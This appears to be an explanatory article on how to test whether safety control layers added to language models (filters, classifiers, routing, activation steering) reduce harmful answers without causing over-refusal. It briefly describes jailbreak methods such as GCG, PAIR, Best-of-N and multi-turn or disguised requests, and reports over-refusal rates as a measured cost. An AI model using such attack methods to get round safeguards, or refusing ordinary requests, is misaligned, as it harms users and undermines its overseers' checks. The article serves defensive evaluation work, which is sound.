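# Evaluating whether an added control layer makes a language model safer without reducing its helpfulness

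## What a control layer is and what is claimed for it

A control layer is a component that a developer adds to a finished language model, without retraining it, to make its behaviour safer. It may be a paragraph of instructions, a second model that screens messages, or a small change to the numbers inside the model while it runs. Developers usually claim that the layer makes the model give fewer harmful answers while keeping it about as useful as before. An evaluator tests this claim by comparing the same model with and without the layer.

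Most control layers belong to the product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In a chat product, the text usually starts with a system prompt, which gives the operator's instructions, followed by the conversation.

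Picking the next token is called decoding. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, from sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose the reply to a doubtful request begins with "Sorry" with probability 90% and with "Sure" with probability 10%. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, temperature 0.5 changes them to roughly 99% and 1%, and temperature 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding. The seed sets the starting point of the random number generator used for sampling, so different seeds can give different answers to the same prompt.

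A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Models learn to refuse late in training. In pre-training they learn general patterns from a very large body of text, and developers then refine them, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. Whether the trained model refuses a given prompt can still depend on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that between 12% and 24% of its test prompts, depending on the model, flipped between refusal and compliance across seeds at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a layer to address this. The layer checks whether the model's greedy answer begins as a refusal, returns that refusal if so, and otherwise samples at high temperature.

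A system can refuse too much or too little. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a legitimate request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

### Where the layers act

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) uses a notation that helps distinguish types of control layer. The user writes a message u, the operator supplies a system prompt s, and the model f produces a reply r = f(s, u). A layer can rewrite s, inspect u, inspect r, or interfere with f itself.

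Safety instructions in the system prompt are the easiest control layer to add. They don't inspect anything. The model reads them along with every message, so they can change any answer, including answers to harmless questions, but they don't guarantee that any answer will be safe. Their effect varies considerably between models. *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) tested a safety policy in the system prompts of three models. Refusals of safe requests rose from 0% to 7.2% on Mistral-7B but did not change on Mixtral-8x22B or Phi-3-mini.

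An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model. It either passes the message on unchanged or returns a fixed refusal without running the model. Skipping the model saves computing time, but the filter has to judge the request without knowing how the model would have handled it. The filter also can't check types of input it wasn't built to process. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a text-only filter contributes nothing when the harmful content is in an image.

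An output filter checks the model's reply and can withhold or replace it. It assesses what the model actually wrote, which is closer to what matters. It adds delay because it must wait for the model to produce text. *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of such filters (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), found that the same detector consistently added more delay when it checked replies than when it checked prompts.

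A filter that reads only the reply can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question, so the AI company Anthropic replaced its separate input and output filters with a single "exchange" classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the reply together with the prompt after each batch of tokens, so it can stop an answer partway. This first version used about 50% more compute than the pair of filters it replaced. The later design screens all traffic with a probe of the model's internal state, which uses very little compute, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains this design for a general audience.

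Routing selects the model's instructions according to the request. In PrimeGuard, a copy of the model receives the operator's full rules, classifies each message as no violation, potential violation or direct violation, and writes brief guidance. The main model then answers with encouragement to be helpful if the message is harmless, or with guidance to refuse politely if it is a direct violation. Potential violations go back to the copy that has the rules for a second check. The router changes the main model's prompt but does not edit its answer.

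Activation steering works inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes this list through many stages. Steering adds a fixed vector at one of them:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original list, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets the strength. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, obtain v by running pairs of contrasting prompts through the model and averaging the difference in activations. A positive α brings out the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. They build on research that found a direction that makes the model refuse when added. Plain steering is applied to every token of every conversation, regardless of what the request means, unless the developer adds a gate that controls when it is applied. It also requires access to the model's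 internals, which outside users of a commercial model normally lack.

Steering can also change behavior it wasn't meant to affect. Li and Kasneci steered models for traits other than refusal, such as self-awareness, and measured how often jailbreaks then succeeded. The average success rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of controls applied after training, treats training and control layers as complements, because training sets broad defaults while a layer can apply a new policy or a local law without changing the model. Many product teams can only add a layer, because they rent the model and cannot alter its weights. Developers also stack layers so that one can catch what another misses, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*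 (2025) describes as defence-in-depth.

### The claim as two hypotheses

The concern that safety measures make models less useful predates control layers. Training from human feedback aimed to make models both helpful and harmless, and these goals conflict, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. The drawbacks of aligning a model became known as the "alignment tax", a term Manczak and colleagues trace to Jan Leike in 2022. In 2024 they coined "guardrail tax" for the corresponding trade-off in layers added afterwards, and proposed PrimeGuard as a way to avoid it. Their results on Mixtral-8x22B support this claim: the share of safe responses rose from 60.8% to 97.0%, the average helpfulness score rose from 4.17 to 4.29 on a five-point scale, and false refusals fell from 0.8% to zero. On Mistral-7B, helpfulness scores also improved, but false refusals rose from 0% to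 10.4%, so whether PrimeGuard made the smaller model less helpful depends on which measure is used.

A testable version of the claim has to settle such things beforehand. Write H₀ for the harmful-answer rate of the baseline, meaning the same model at the same settings without the layer, and H₁ for the rate with it. Write B₀ and B₁ for the share of benign requests that receive a helpful answer in each condition. The claim is then a pair of hypotheses:

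- Safety: H₁ < H₀.
- Helpfulness: B₀ − B₁ ≤ δ, where δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the evaluator has agreed in advance to accept.

The layer must make the model safer and preserve its helpfulness in the same system at the same setting. Meeting only one of these requirements is not enough, because a layer that blocks everything would make the model safer and one that does nothing would preserve its helpfulness.

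Both the safety claim and the helpfulness claim need testing. Wang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the replies. Averaged over nine kinds of jailbreak, the harmful-answer rate of Llama-3-8B was 30.3% with this defence and 23.7% without it. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how an existing method, conditional activation steering, affected the helpfulness of Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance with safe prompts that merely sound dangerous fell from 93.6% to 87.6%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4% because the method's gate misclassified many mathematics questions as harmful requests. Testing only safe prompts that sound dangerous would have missed nearly all of this damage.

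The margin δ matters because studies often conclude that a layer does not reduce helpfulness merely because they found no statistically significant difference with and without it. Small studies rarely find a significant difference, even when the layer does reduce helpfulness. Suppose the baseline answers all 50 benign prompts in a test and the layer blocks five of them, a loss of ten percentage points. If prompts were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as five to none would still occur about 6% of the time. This is above the customary 5% cut-off, so the study would report "no significant loss". Even if the layer blocks none of the 50 prompts, it may still reduce helpfulness, because a layer that wrongly blocks 3% of benign requests will block none in a random sample of 50 about 22% of the time.

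Fifty prompts is a realistic sample size. Abdulkadir used 50 for each of three test sets and acknowledges that the confidence intervals are wide as a result. A test of this size can reveal a large drop in helpfulness, but showing that the loss stays below two or three points requires a larger sample and a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss bigger than δ.

### Four outcomes, and why a good filter may change little

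Every test request is either harmful or benign, and the system either answers or refuses it, with a block by the layer counted as a refusal. This gives four outcomes. Answering a harmful request is the failure the layer exists to prevent, and refusing a benign one is over-refusal. The other two, refusing a harmful request and answering a benign one, are the desired outcomes. Zhang and colleagues stress the need for results on both harmful and benign requests: "no safety number here is readable without its benign counterpart".

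Papers on filters often report how well the filter sorts prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an F1 score of 95.26% for its guard model, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It also reports a false positive rate of 4.00% on one set of prompts that sound alarming but are safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, mainly on classification accuracy. These results are useful for judging a filter, but they do not show how the whole system performs, because the model behind the filter already refuses some requests.

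An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A model receives 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, and either of two filters could be added to it. Each filter flags 80 of the harmful requests and 4 of the benign ones, so their scores as classifiers are identical.

| Outcome | Model alone | With filter A | With filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answered | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Harmful refused | 90 | 98 | 92 |
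| Benign answered | 95 | 94 | 91 |
| Benign refused | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Filter A catches eight of the ten harmful requests that the model would have answered. Filter B catches only two of them, and its other 78 correct alarms are for requests that the model would have refused anyway. Each filter also wrongly flags four benign requests. The model was already refusing three of the four that A flags, but it would have answered all four that B flags.

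Some real filters behave like B. When Wang and colleagues placed Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, in front of Llama-3-8B, it stopped about 30% of the jailbreak attempts, but the harmful-answer rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%. Ranking filters by catch rate can also put them in the wrong order. Another guard model, GuardReasoner, let 28.0% of attempts past when it checked prompts and 14.1% when it checked replies, but the version that checked prompts left slightly fewer harmful answers, 13.5% against 14.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reply-checking version blocks more of the attempts that the model would have refused on its own.

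The size of the benefit also depends on how often the model would give harmful answers without the control layer. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the same guard cut harmful answers from 6% to 0% on one model and from 60% to 2% on another. If a developer quotes the 58-point drop, that figure reflects the second model's high starting rate as much as the guard's effectiveness.

An evaluation of lost helpfulness should also separate the filters' refusals from the model's own. For chemistry-related queries, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters blocked an additional 3.4% that the model had not refused. Anyone who runs the system can make this count, because the filters replace a blocked reply with a fixed message that is easy to tell from a refusal the model wrote. The count shows which component refused, but to learn how many harmful answers the filters prevented,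 the evaluator has to run the same requests through the model without them.

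## Setting up the comparison and choosing the prompts

An evaluator who runs each prompt with and without the control layer has to keep everything else the same: the model version, the operator's system prompt, the decoding settings such as temperature, the tools, the limit on answer length and the judge that labels the answers. Any other difference between the two runs will look like an effect of the layer.

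### How unnoticed changes produce false effects

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models, each by itself and inside three scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that organises a model's work, for example by dividing a task among several calls to the model. One of the three is a kind of control layer in which a second copy of the model checks each answer for harm, bias and errors, and the first copy can then revise it. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers, and scored 60,112 of them.

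One set of results in the study came from the wrong model. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a February 2026 post about the study, ranks Gemini 3 Pro as the most sycophantic of the six models, meaning the most inclined to agree with the user, because it resisted pressure to agree in only 6.0% of cases. Gringras later discovered that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced all 2,000 answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro on this test, and removed them. A similar error would arise in a test of a control layer if the provider updated the model between the runs with and without the layer. Recording which version answered each prompt guards against this, as does alternating between the two conditions instead of finishing one before starting the other.

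An equal limit on answer length can be unfair if the layer makes answers longer. Gringras had planned to allow 1,024 tokens for the bare model and 2,048 inside a scaffold, but a configuration error set the limit to 1,024 for both. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model reason and use simple tools before it answers. The scoring program could not find an answer in 3.4% of Gemini's multiple-choice replies under ReAct, compared with 1.0% without the scaffold. The limit probably cut some of these replies short. If replies without a readable answer are counted as unsafe, ReAct appears to lower the safety score by 1.6 percentage points. If they are left out, it appears to raise the score by 0.6 points. The limit should be high enough that answers rarely reach it in either run, and the evaluator should decide beforehand how to score replies without a readable answer.

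Scoring programs can also distort a comparison. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, one of Gringras's programs looked for a single capital letter as the chosen option, so it counted the pronoun in replies such as "I can determine that" as option I. Because one framework produced long replies and another produced single letters, the bug helped create a 48-point gap between them, which fell to 15 points after the bug was fixed. Gringras found it only by reading raw answers next to their scores. Changing the judge can matter just as much. A keyword search flagged 39.3% of one set of intermediate answers for leaking information, while a language-model judge flagged 4.4%. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore got different scores for one model on the same mathematics test in 2024,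 and traced the discrepancy to answer parsing and token limits.

Instructions also need care, because the control layer and the test may both use the system prompt. When Gringras put a benchmark's strict instructions into a scaffold's system prompt, the scaffold stopped working in all ten cases tried. An evaluator who missed this would be comparing the baseline with itself. A guard model's own instructions can also affect its accuracy. Richard Young tested five guard models with seven instruction templates each in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

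### Placebos, simple alternatives and ablations

A clean comparison with the baseline shows that the layer as a whole changed something. Further runs are necessary to find out why.

| Run | What the evaluator does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Replaces the layer with something of equal size that has no safety content | Any added text or disturbance would have had this effect |
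| Simple alternative | Replaces the layer with one plain safety instruction | A much cheaper measure works equally well |
| Ablation | Removes one part of the layer and keeps the rest | The part contributes nothing |

The right placebo depends on the layer. For a long safety prompt, it is a neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the company's products. For a filter, it is a program that blocks the same share of requests at random. For activation steering, it is a random vector with the same length as the steering vector. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, the cosine between the two vectors is typically only about 1/√4096, or 1/64. The random vector disturbs the model by the same amount but carries almost none of the intended meaning. If it raises refusals as much as the steering vector does, the disturbance itself is the likely cause. One random vector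 may have an effect by chance, so the evaluator should try several.

To separate the effect of safety instructions from that of the scaffold containing them, Gringras compared three versions of a scaffold. Each made four calls to the model, and they differed only in wording, from neutral to strongly focused on bias. The models were tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The neutral version changed accuracy by less than 4 points on every model. The most insistent version, with instructions to look for bias and rigorously reconsider, lowered accuracy on all six models, by 2.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 on Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss came from questions whose answer was in the passage. On these, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, so wording meant to make the models fairer made them less useful.

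The neutral run also helps evaluators avoid overestimating a layer's effect. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, wording that warned about misconceptions raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 69.0% to 87.7%. The neutral version had already raised it to 79.3%, so the warning accounts for at most 8.4 of the 18.7 points. These results are descriptive, based on 300 questions per test, without the significance tests that Gringras had planned.

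Comparing a complicated layer with a simple alternative shows whether the added complexity is worthwhile. Suppose a layer of three classifiers cuts the harmful-answer rate from 20% to 5%, while a single sentence in the system prompt cuts it to 6%. The classifiers then lower the rate by one percentage point more than the sentence does, but they add computing time and delay. The evaluator has to test the sentence on the same model, because the effect of safety instructions differs so much between models.

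Ablations show which part of a control layer causes its benefit or harm. Gringras's third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls and combines the results. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning did not cause the drop. Gringras then noticed that the separate calls rarely included the multiple-choice options, and ran a version that restored them. Opus gave 189 safe answers out of 200 by itself, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered (186 − 157)/(189 − 157), or 91%, of the loss. The same change recovered 40% of the loss for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. A strict ablation would change one thing at a time, but the restored version also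 told the model to consider the options.

Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. If an input filter and an output filter both stop the same attacks, removing either one alone lets none of those attacks through, so each filter looks useless. The evaluator also needs a run with both filters removed.

### Which prompts to test

The test needs at least four kinds of prompt. Plainly harmful requests check the layer's basic function, but a well-trained model already refuses most of them, so the layer has little to prevent. Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording, perhaps presented as part of a job or a research project, usually produce more failures.

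Benign requests that sound alarming show whether the layer reacts to a request's wording or its meaning. It helps to match each one to a harmful request on the same topic and in similar language, but give it a legitimate purpose. Ordinary requests such as mathematics, translation and coding are the fourth kind. A safety layer can affect these too, as Kwon and colleagues' steering results show, but they are easy to neglect because people don't expect it to.

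Somebody has to decide which requests and answers count as harmful, based on where the system will operate. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study of chatbots for refugees, Pakzad and Nissani point out that advising a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy may look harmless under a general safety policy but could lead to arrest or persecution.

The same study shows why tests need several languages. Pakzad and Nissani wrote 30 scenarios in English, translated them into Farsi and had three chatbots answer all 60. Three guardrails then scored every answer, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning. Changing the policy's language changed the scores from one guardrail, Glider, by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4 in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. Scores from another, FlowJudge, which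 used a scale from 1 to 5, changed that much in 0% to 3% of cases. However, FlowJudge gave high scores to nearly everything, so its scores may have been stable only because it was lenient. Both guardrails ran only once, so it is unclear how much of Glider's variation was random. Human-checked translations let the evaluator change the language while keeping the request the same.

An attacker can spread a harmful request over many messages that each look innocent, and a test with single prompts will miss this. Conversations of several turns are harder to compare, though, because the runs with and without the layer diverge once the layer changes a reply. The evaluator can send the same scripted messages in both runs, but later messages may no longer fit the replies. Alternatively, a second language model can play the user and respond to each reply. This is more realistic, but it adds variation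 from the simulated user to the comparison.

### Tuning prompts and held-out prompts

Developers adjust a layer by trying it on prompts and then rewriting instructions, moving a filter's threshold or changing the strength of steering. Each adjustment fits the layer more closely to those prompts, so its results on them will be better than its results on new prompts. The evaluator should therefore divide every prompt set into a tuning part, which the developer may use freely, and a held-out part, which stays unused until the layer is final. If the developer changes the layer after seeing the held-out results, those prompts have become tuning prompts and the next test needs new ones.

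Related prompts should go in the same part of the set, either the tuning part or the held-out part. Suppose a set contains 100 harmful requests in five wordings each, and a program assigns each of the 500 prompts to one of the two parts by coin toss. The chance that all five wordings of a request land in the same part is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so about 94 of the requests would appear in both parts. The held-out test would then mostly measure performance on requests already used for tuning. To prevent this, the program should assign each request together with all its rewordings and translations. To learn how the layer handles new types of attack, the evaluator should keep entire types out of the tuning part.

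Prompt sets that are meant to be separate can easily overlap. Gringras planned to test neutral and bias-focused wording on new questions, but all 600 questions in the test had already appeared in the main study.

### Public prompts, new prompts and contamination

Held-out prompts from a public collection may still have been in the layer's training data. A guard model trained on those prompts may classify them correctly without having learned to detect harm in general. Young proposes this problem, called contamination, as a possible explanation for a striking result.

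Young compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 were known jailbreaks, standard harmful requests and ordinary conversations from public sources. The other 145 were new, and most presented a harmful aim as business, research or some other plausible activity. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Among the nine models with separate figures for the two sets, Qwen3Guard ranked first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones.

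Part of the general decline comes simply from the mix of benign and harmful prompts. Roughly 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard model that lets almost everything through will score much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B correctly passed 97.3% of all benign prompts and caught 21.8% of all harmful ones. If both rates had been the same in each set, its accuracy would still have dropped from about 51% to 27%. Its accuracy actually dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%, so the different mix explains nearly all of this model's drop.

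The same calculation for Qwen3Guard predicts a drop of only about 3 points, but the actual drop was 57. Its overall rates imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about 30% of the harmful new ones. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the drop either, since the margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 points.

Several explanations besides contamination are possible. The new prompts hide their purpose, so they may be harder even for a guard model that has never seen the public ones. Young wrote them for the study and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to work. Some labels are also debatable. In one prompt, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Young counts this as an attack, but an employee might ask the same thing, so a guard model that allows it is not clearly wrong.

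Young accepts that the results cannot prove contamination. The two sets differ in whether the prompts were public and in how they hide their purpose, so the comparison cannot separate these causes. A better test would add new prompts written in the style of the public ones. A guard model that had memorised the public prompts would do worse on the new ones, while one that only struggled with disguised requests would not. Whatever the cause, Qwen3Guard's score of 91.0% is a poor guide to how it handles disguised requests.

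### Why a single safety score is unreliable

The format of a question can also affect how safe a model appears. Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the rate of safe answers from 33.7% to 53.3% on the sycophancy test, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA, and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ.

The scoring method changed along with the format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could have caused part of the increase in safety scores. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A judge that was equally lenient on every test would not produce this pattern, but one that was lenient only on the safety tests could.

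The size of the effect on BBQ is also uncertain. Gringras reported a gap of 16.2 points in the study's first version, from February 2026, and 4.8 points in the October revision. The gap shrank because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed the same.

The format and the test also affect which model looks safest:

| Model | BBQ, with options | BBQ, open-ended | Sycophancy test, with options | Sycophancy test, open-ended |
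|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0% | 99.2% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.2% | 97.5% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

When the questions include answer options, GPT-5.2 ranks last on BBQ and first on sycophancy. Without the options, Opus ranks first on sycophancy. The BBQ ranking is fragile because only eight answers out of 120 separate the top model from the bottom one. The open-ended BBQ scores are all 97.5% or higher, which leaves almost no room for a control layer to show an improvement.

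An average can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Across the four safety tests, the critic scaffold lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. But it lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points, raised TruthfulQA by 4.1 and sycophancy resistance by 2.1, and barely changed the score on a test of appropriate refusals. The average also depends on how many questions each test contributes. With twice as many TruthfulQA questions and the same effects, the average change would have been about +0.4 points, and the critic would have seemed to make the models slightly safer.

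Averaging over models causes the same problem. Map-reduce changed average sycophancy resistance by 0.4 points, but resistance fell by 16.8 points for Opus and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4.

Gringras also estimated how far an overall score reflects lasting differences between models rather than the choice of tests and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely), the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. This interval, based on five models, is too wide to justify relying on an overall score when deciding whether to release a system, though it does not prove that such scores are worthless. For a control layer, the evaluator should report changes in harmful and helpful answers separately, for each model and each set of prompts.

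## Measuring harmful outputs

The harmful-answer rate depends on who or what judges the answers. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so most studies use an automatic judge. The simplest judges only check for signs of a refusal, while others rate how harmful an answer is or how much usable detail it contains.

### Matching refusal phrases

Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Some researchers still use this method because it takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 refusal phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 responses and a language-model judge as its second.

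Phrase matching makes mistakes in both directions. A reply that consists only of "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as harmful even though no guide follows. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but this is illegal" and then gives working instructions counts as a refusal. Some lists of refusal phrases include the single word "illegal". *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that word in 15.33% of its harmful prompts, so a model that only repeats the request can appear to refuse it.

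A control layer can easily distort the measured rate of harmful outputs. If a system prompt tells the model to warn users about illegal acts, the measured rate will fall even if the instructions the model gives after each warning are as harmful as before.

### Yes/no judges

A yes/no judge takes the request and the reply together and labels the reply harmful or harmless. It can be a general language model with written instructions or a classifier trained for the task. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, provides 400 harmful requests and a classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to recognise whether a reply carries out the requested behaviour. Many later studies use its requests, its classifier or both.

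These judges can also rate a reply as harmful when it agrees to help but contains nothing harmful. Yang and colleagues count a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for achieving it. They gave GPT-4o the judging instructions from JailbreakBench, another 2024 benchmark. Those instructions explicitly classify an affirmative opening with no harmful content as safe, but GPT-4o still gave such replies an average score of 0.961, where 1 means harmful. For a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it gave the empty reply 1.000 and gave 0.667 to a reply that described actual methods under an academic pretext.

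The overall scores in *HarmMetric Eval* understate how accurately judges label individual replies. The HarmBench classifier scores 0.436 out of 1, but a yes/no judge earns credit for a prompt only if it correctly labels all four harmful replies and all three safe ones. A judge with a 90% chance of labeling each reply correctly, independently of the others, would earn credit for only about 48% of prompts (0.9⁷).

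The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the same instructions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to the same answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the test. Averaged over the models, the rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with 3.5 for cybercrime and 4.3 for chemical and biological threats. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version is most accurate. But the results show that an evaluator has to keep both the judge and its instructions the same across measurements, and publish the instructions.

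Yes/no labels also hide partial compliance. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers as safe, harmful or ambiguous. They labelled 108 as ambiguous, but the sample deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges had disagreed. GPT-4o's label matched the human label for 103 (78%) of the other 132 answers.

### Graded severity

A severity scale can show that a layer has turned highly harmful answers into mildly harmful ones, while a yes/no judge would count both as harmful. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses such a scale for both prompts and responses. Annotators at Microsoft labelled 1,250 pairs from 0 (safe) to 3 (high) for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, without a system prompt or content filter.

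The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. The study's other figures imply that about 364 of the 447 equally severe pairs were harmless prompts with harmless responses. They also imply that 854 prompts were harmful, of which only about 83, or 10%, received a response of the same severity. In total, 141 responses were harmful: 95 at the low level, 39 at medium and 7 at high.

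Of the 40 responses that were more severe than their prompts, 32 followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe. An input filter could not reasonably catch these cases, because the harm first appears in the response. Of these 32 responses, 29 were rated low severity and 3 medium. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity level, so these rates do not describe ordinary traffic. To evaluate a control layer this way, an evaluator would label each test's prompt, the baseline's answer and the answer with the layer.

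Severity scores can also be badly wrong. Yang and colleagues tested a 1-to-5 scale that earlier researchers had used to study fine-tuned models. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave an average score of 4.66 to replies that only repeated the harmful prompt, but 4.01 to harmful replies that began with a refusal and then complied.

Automatic graders may also do much better on prompts than on responses. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 91.7% of the harmful labels in prompts but only 47.9% of those in responses. The share of its flags that were correct fell from 82.0% to 23.1%. Much of that drop was due to the rarity of harmful responses, because the figures imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged similar shares of harmless labels, about 4% for prompts and 5% for responses. Rarity does not explain why it missed so many harmful responses. A grader's accuracy on prompts is therefore poor evidence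 that it can measure harm in responses.

### Rubric scores for usable detail

StrongREJECT, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, addresses "empty jailbreaks", meaning replies that do not refuse but offer nothing useful. Its judge decides whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. For other replies, the scoring program rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, so a reply rated 4 for convincingness and 2 for specificity gets (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. Putting a disclaimer in front of harmful instructions generally does not lower the score. Anthropic also used rubrics to score answers when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers.

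A confident, detailed recipe that would not work can still score highly, because neither rating depends on whether the information is correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews research that found that many apparent jailbreak successes contain invented or useless instructions, and that some models give harmful-sounding answers that are deliberately wrong. Evaluators need subject knowledge to detect these answers. They also have to decide whether a useless answer counts as a failure, since the model complied but gave the attacker little help.

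### How reliable judges are under attack

Developers usually check judges against human labels on fairly ordinary outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on outputs from jailbreak attempts. The outputs came from sending 100 of HarmBench's requests to four open models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The paper repeated the plain requests and also used four attacks. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and a variant uses a judge's scores to guide the search. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with random changes to the request's characters.

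A version of StrongREJECT trained as a classifier scored all the outputs, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 and annotators hired through Labelbox labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. Labels ran from 1 to 5, and 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its information was wrong. By this standard, 1,437 outputs (22%) were harmful and the other 5,205 (78%) were harmless, and therefore false positives from StrongREJECT, although the paper swaps the two percentages.

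The researchers then tested the four judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to one of its captions. The researchers attribute the errors to three differences between these outputs and the ones on which developers validate judges:

- **Attack shift:** attacks can produce garbled or unusual text that a judge rarely met in training.
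- **Model shift:** each model has its own style, and a judge validated on one model may misread another.
- **Data shift:** some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

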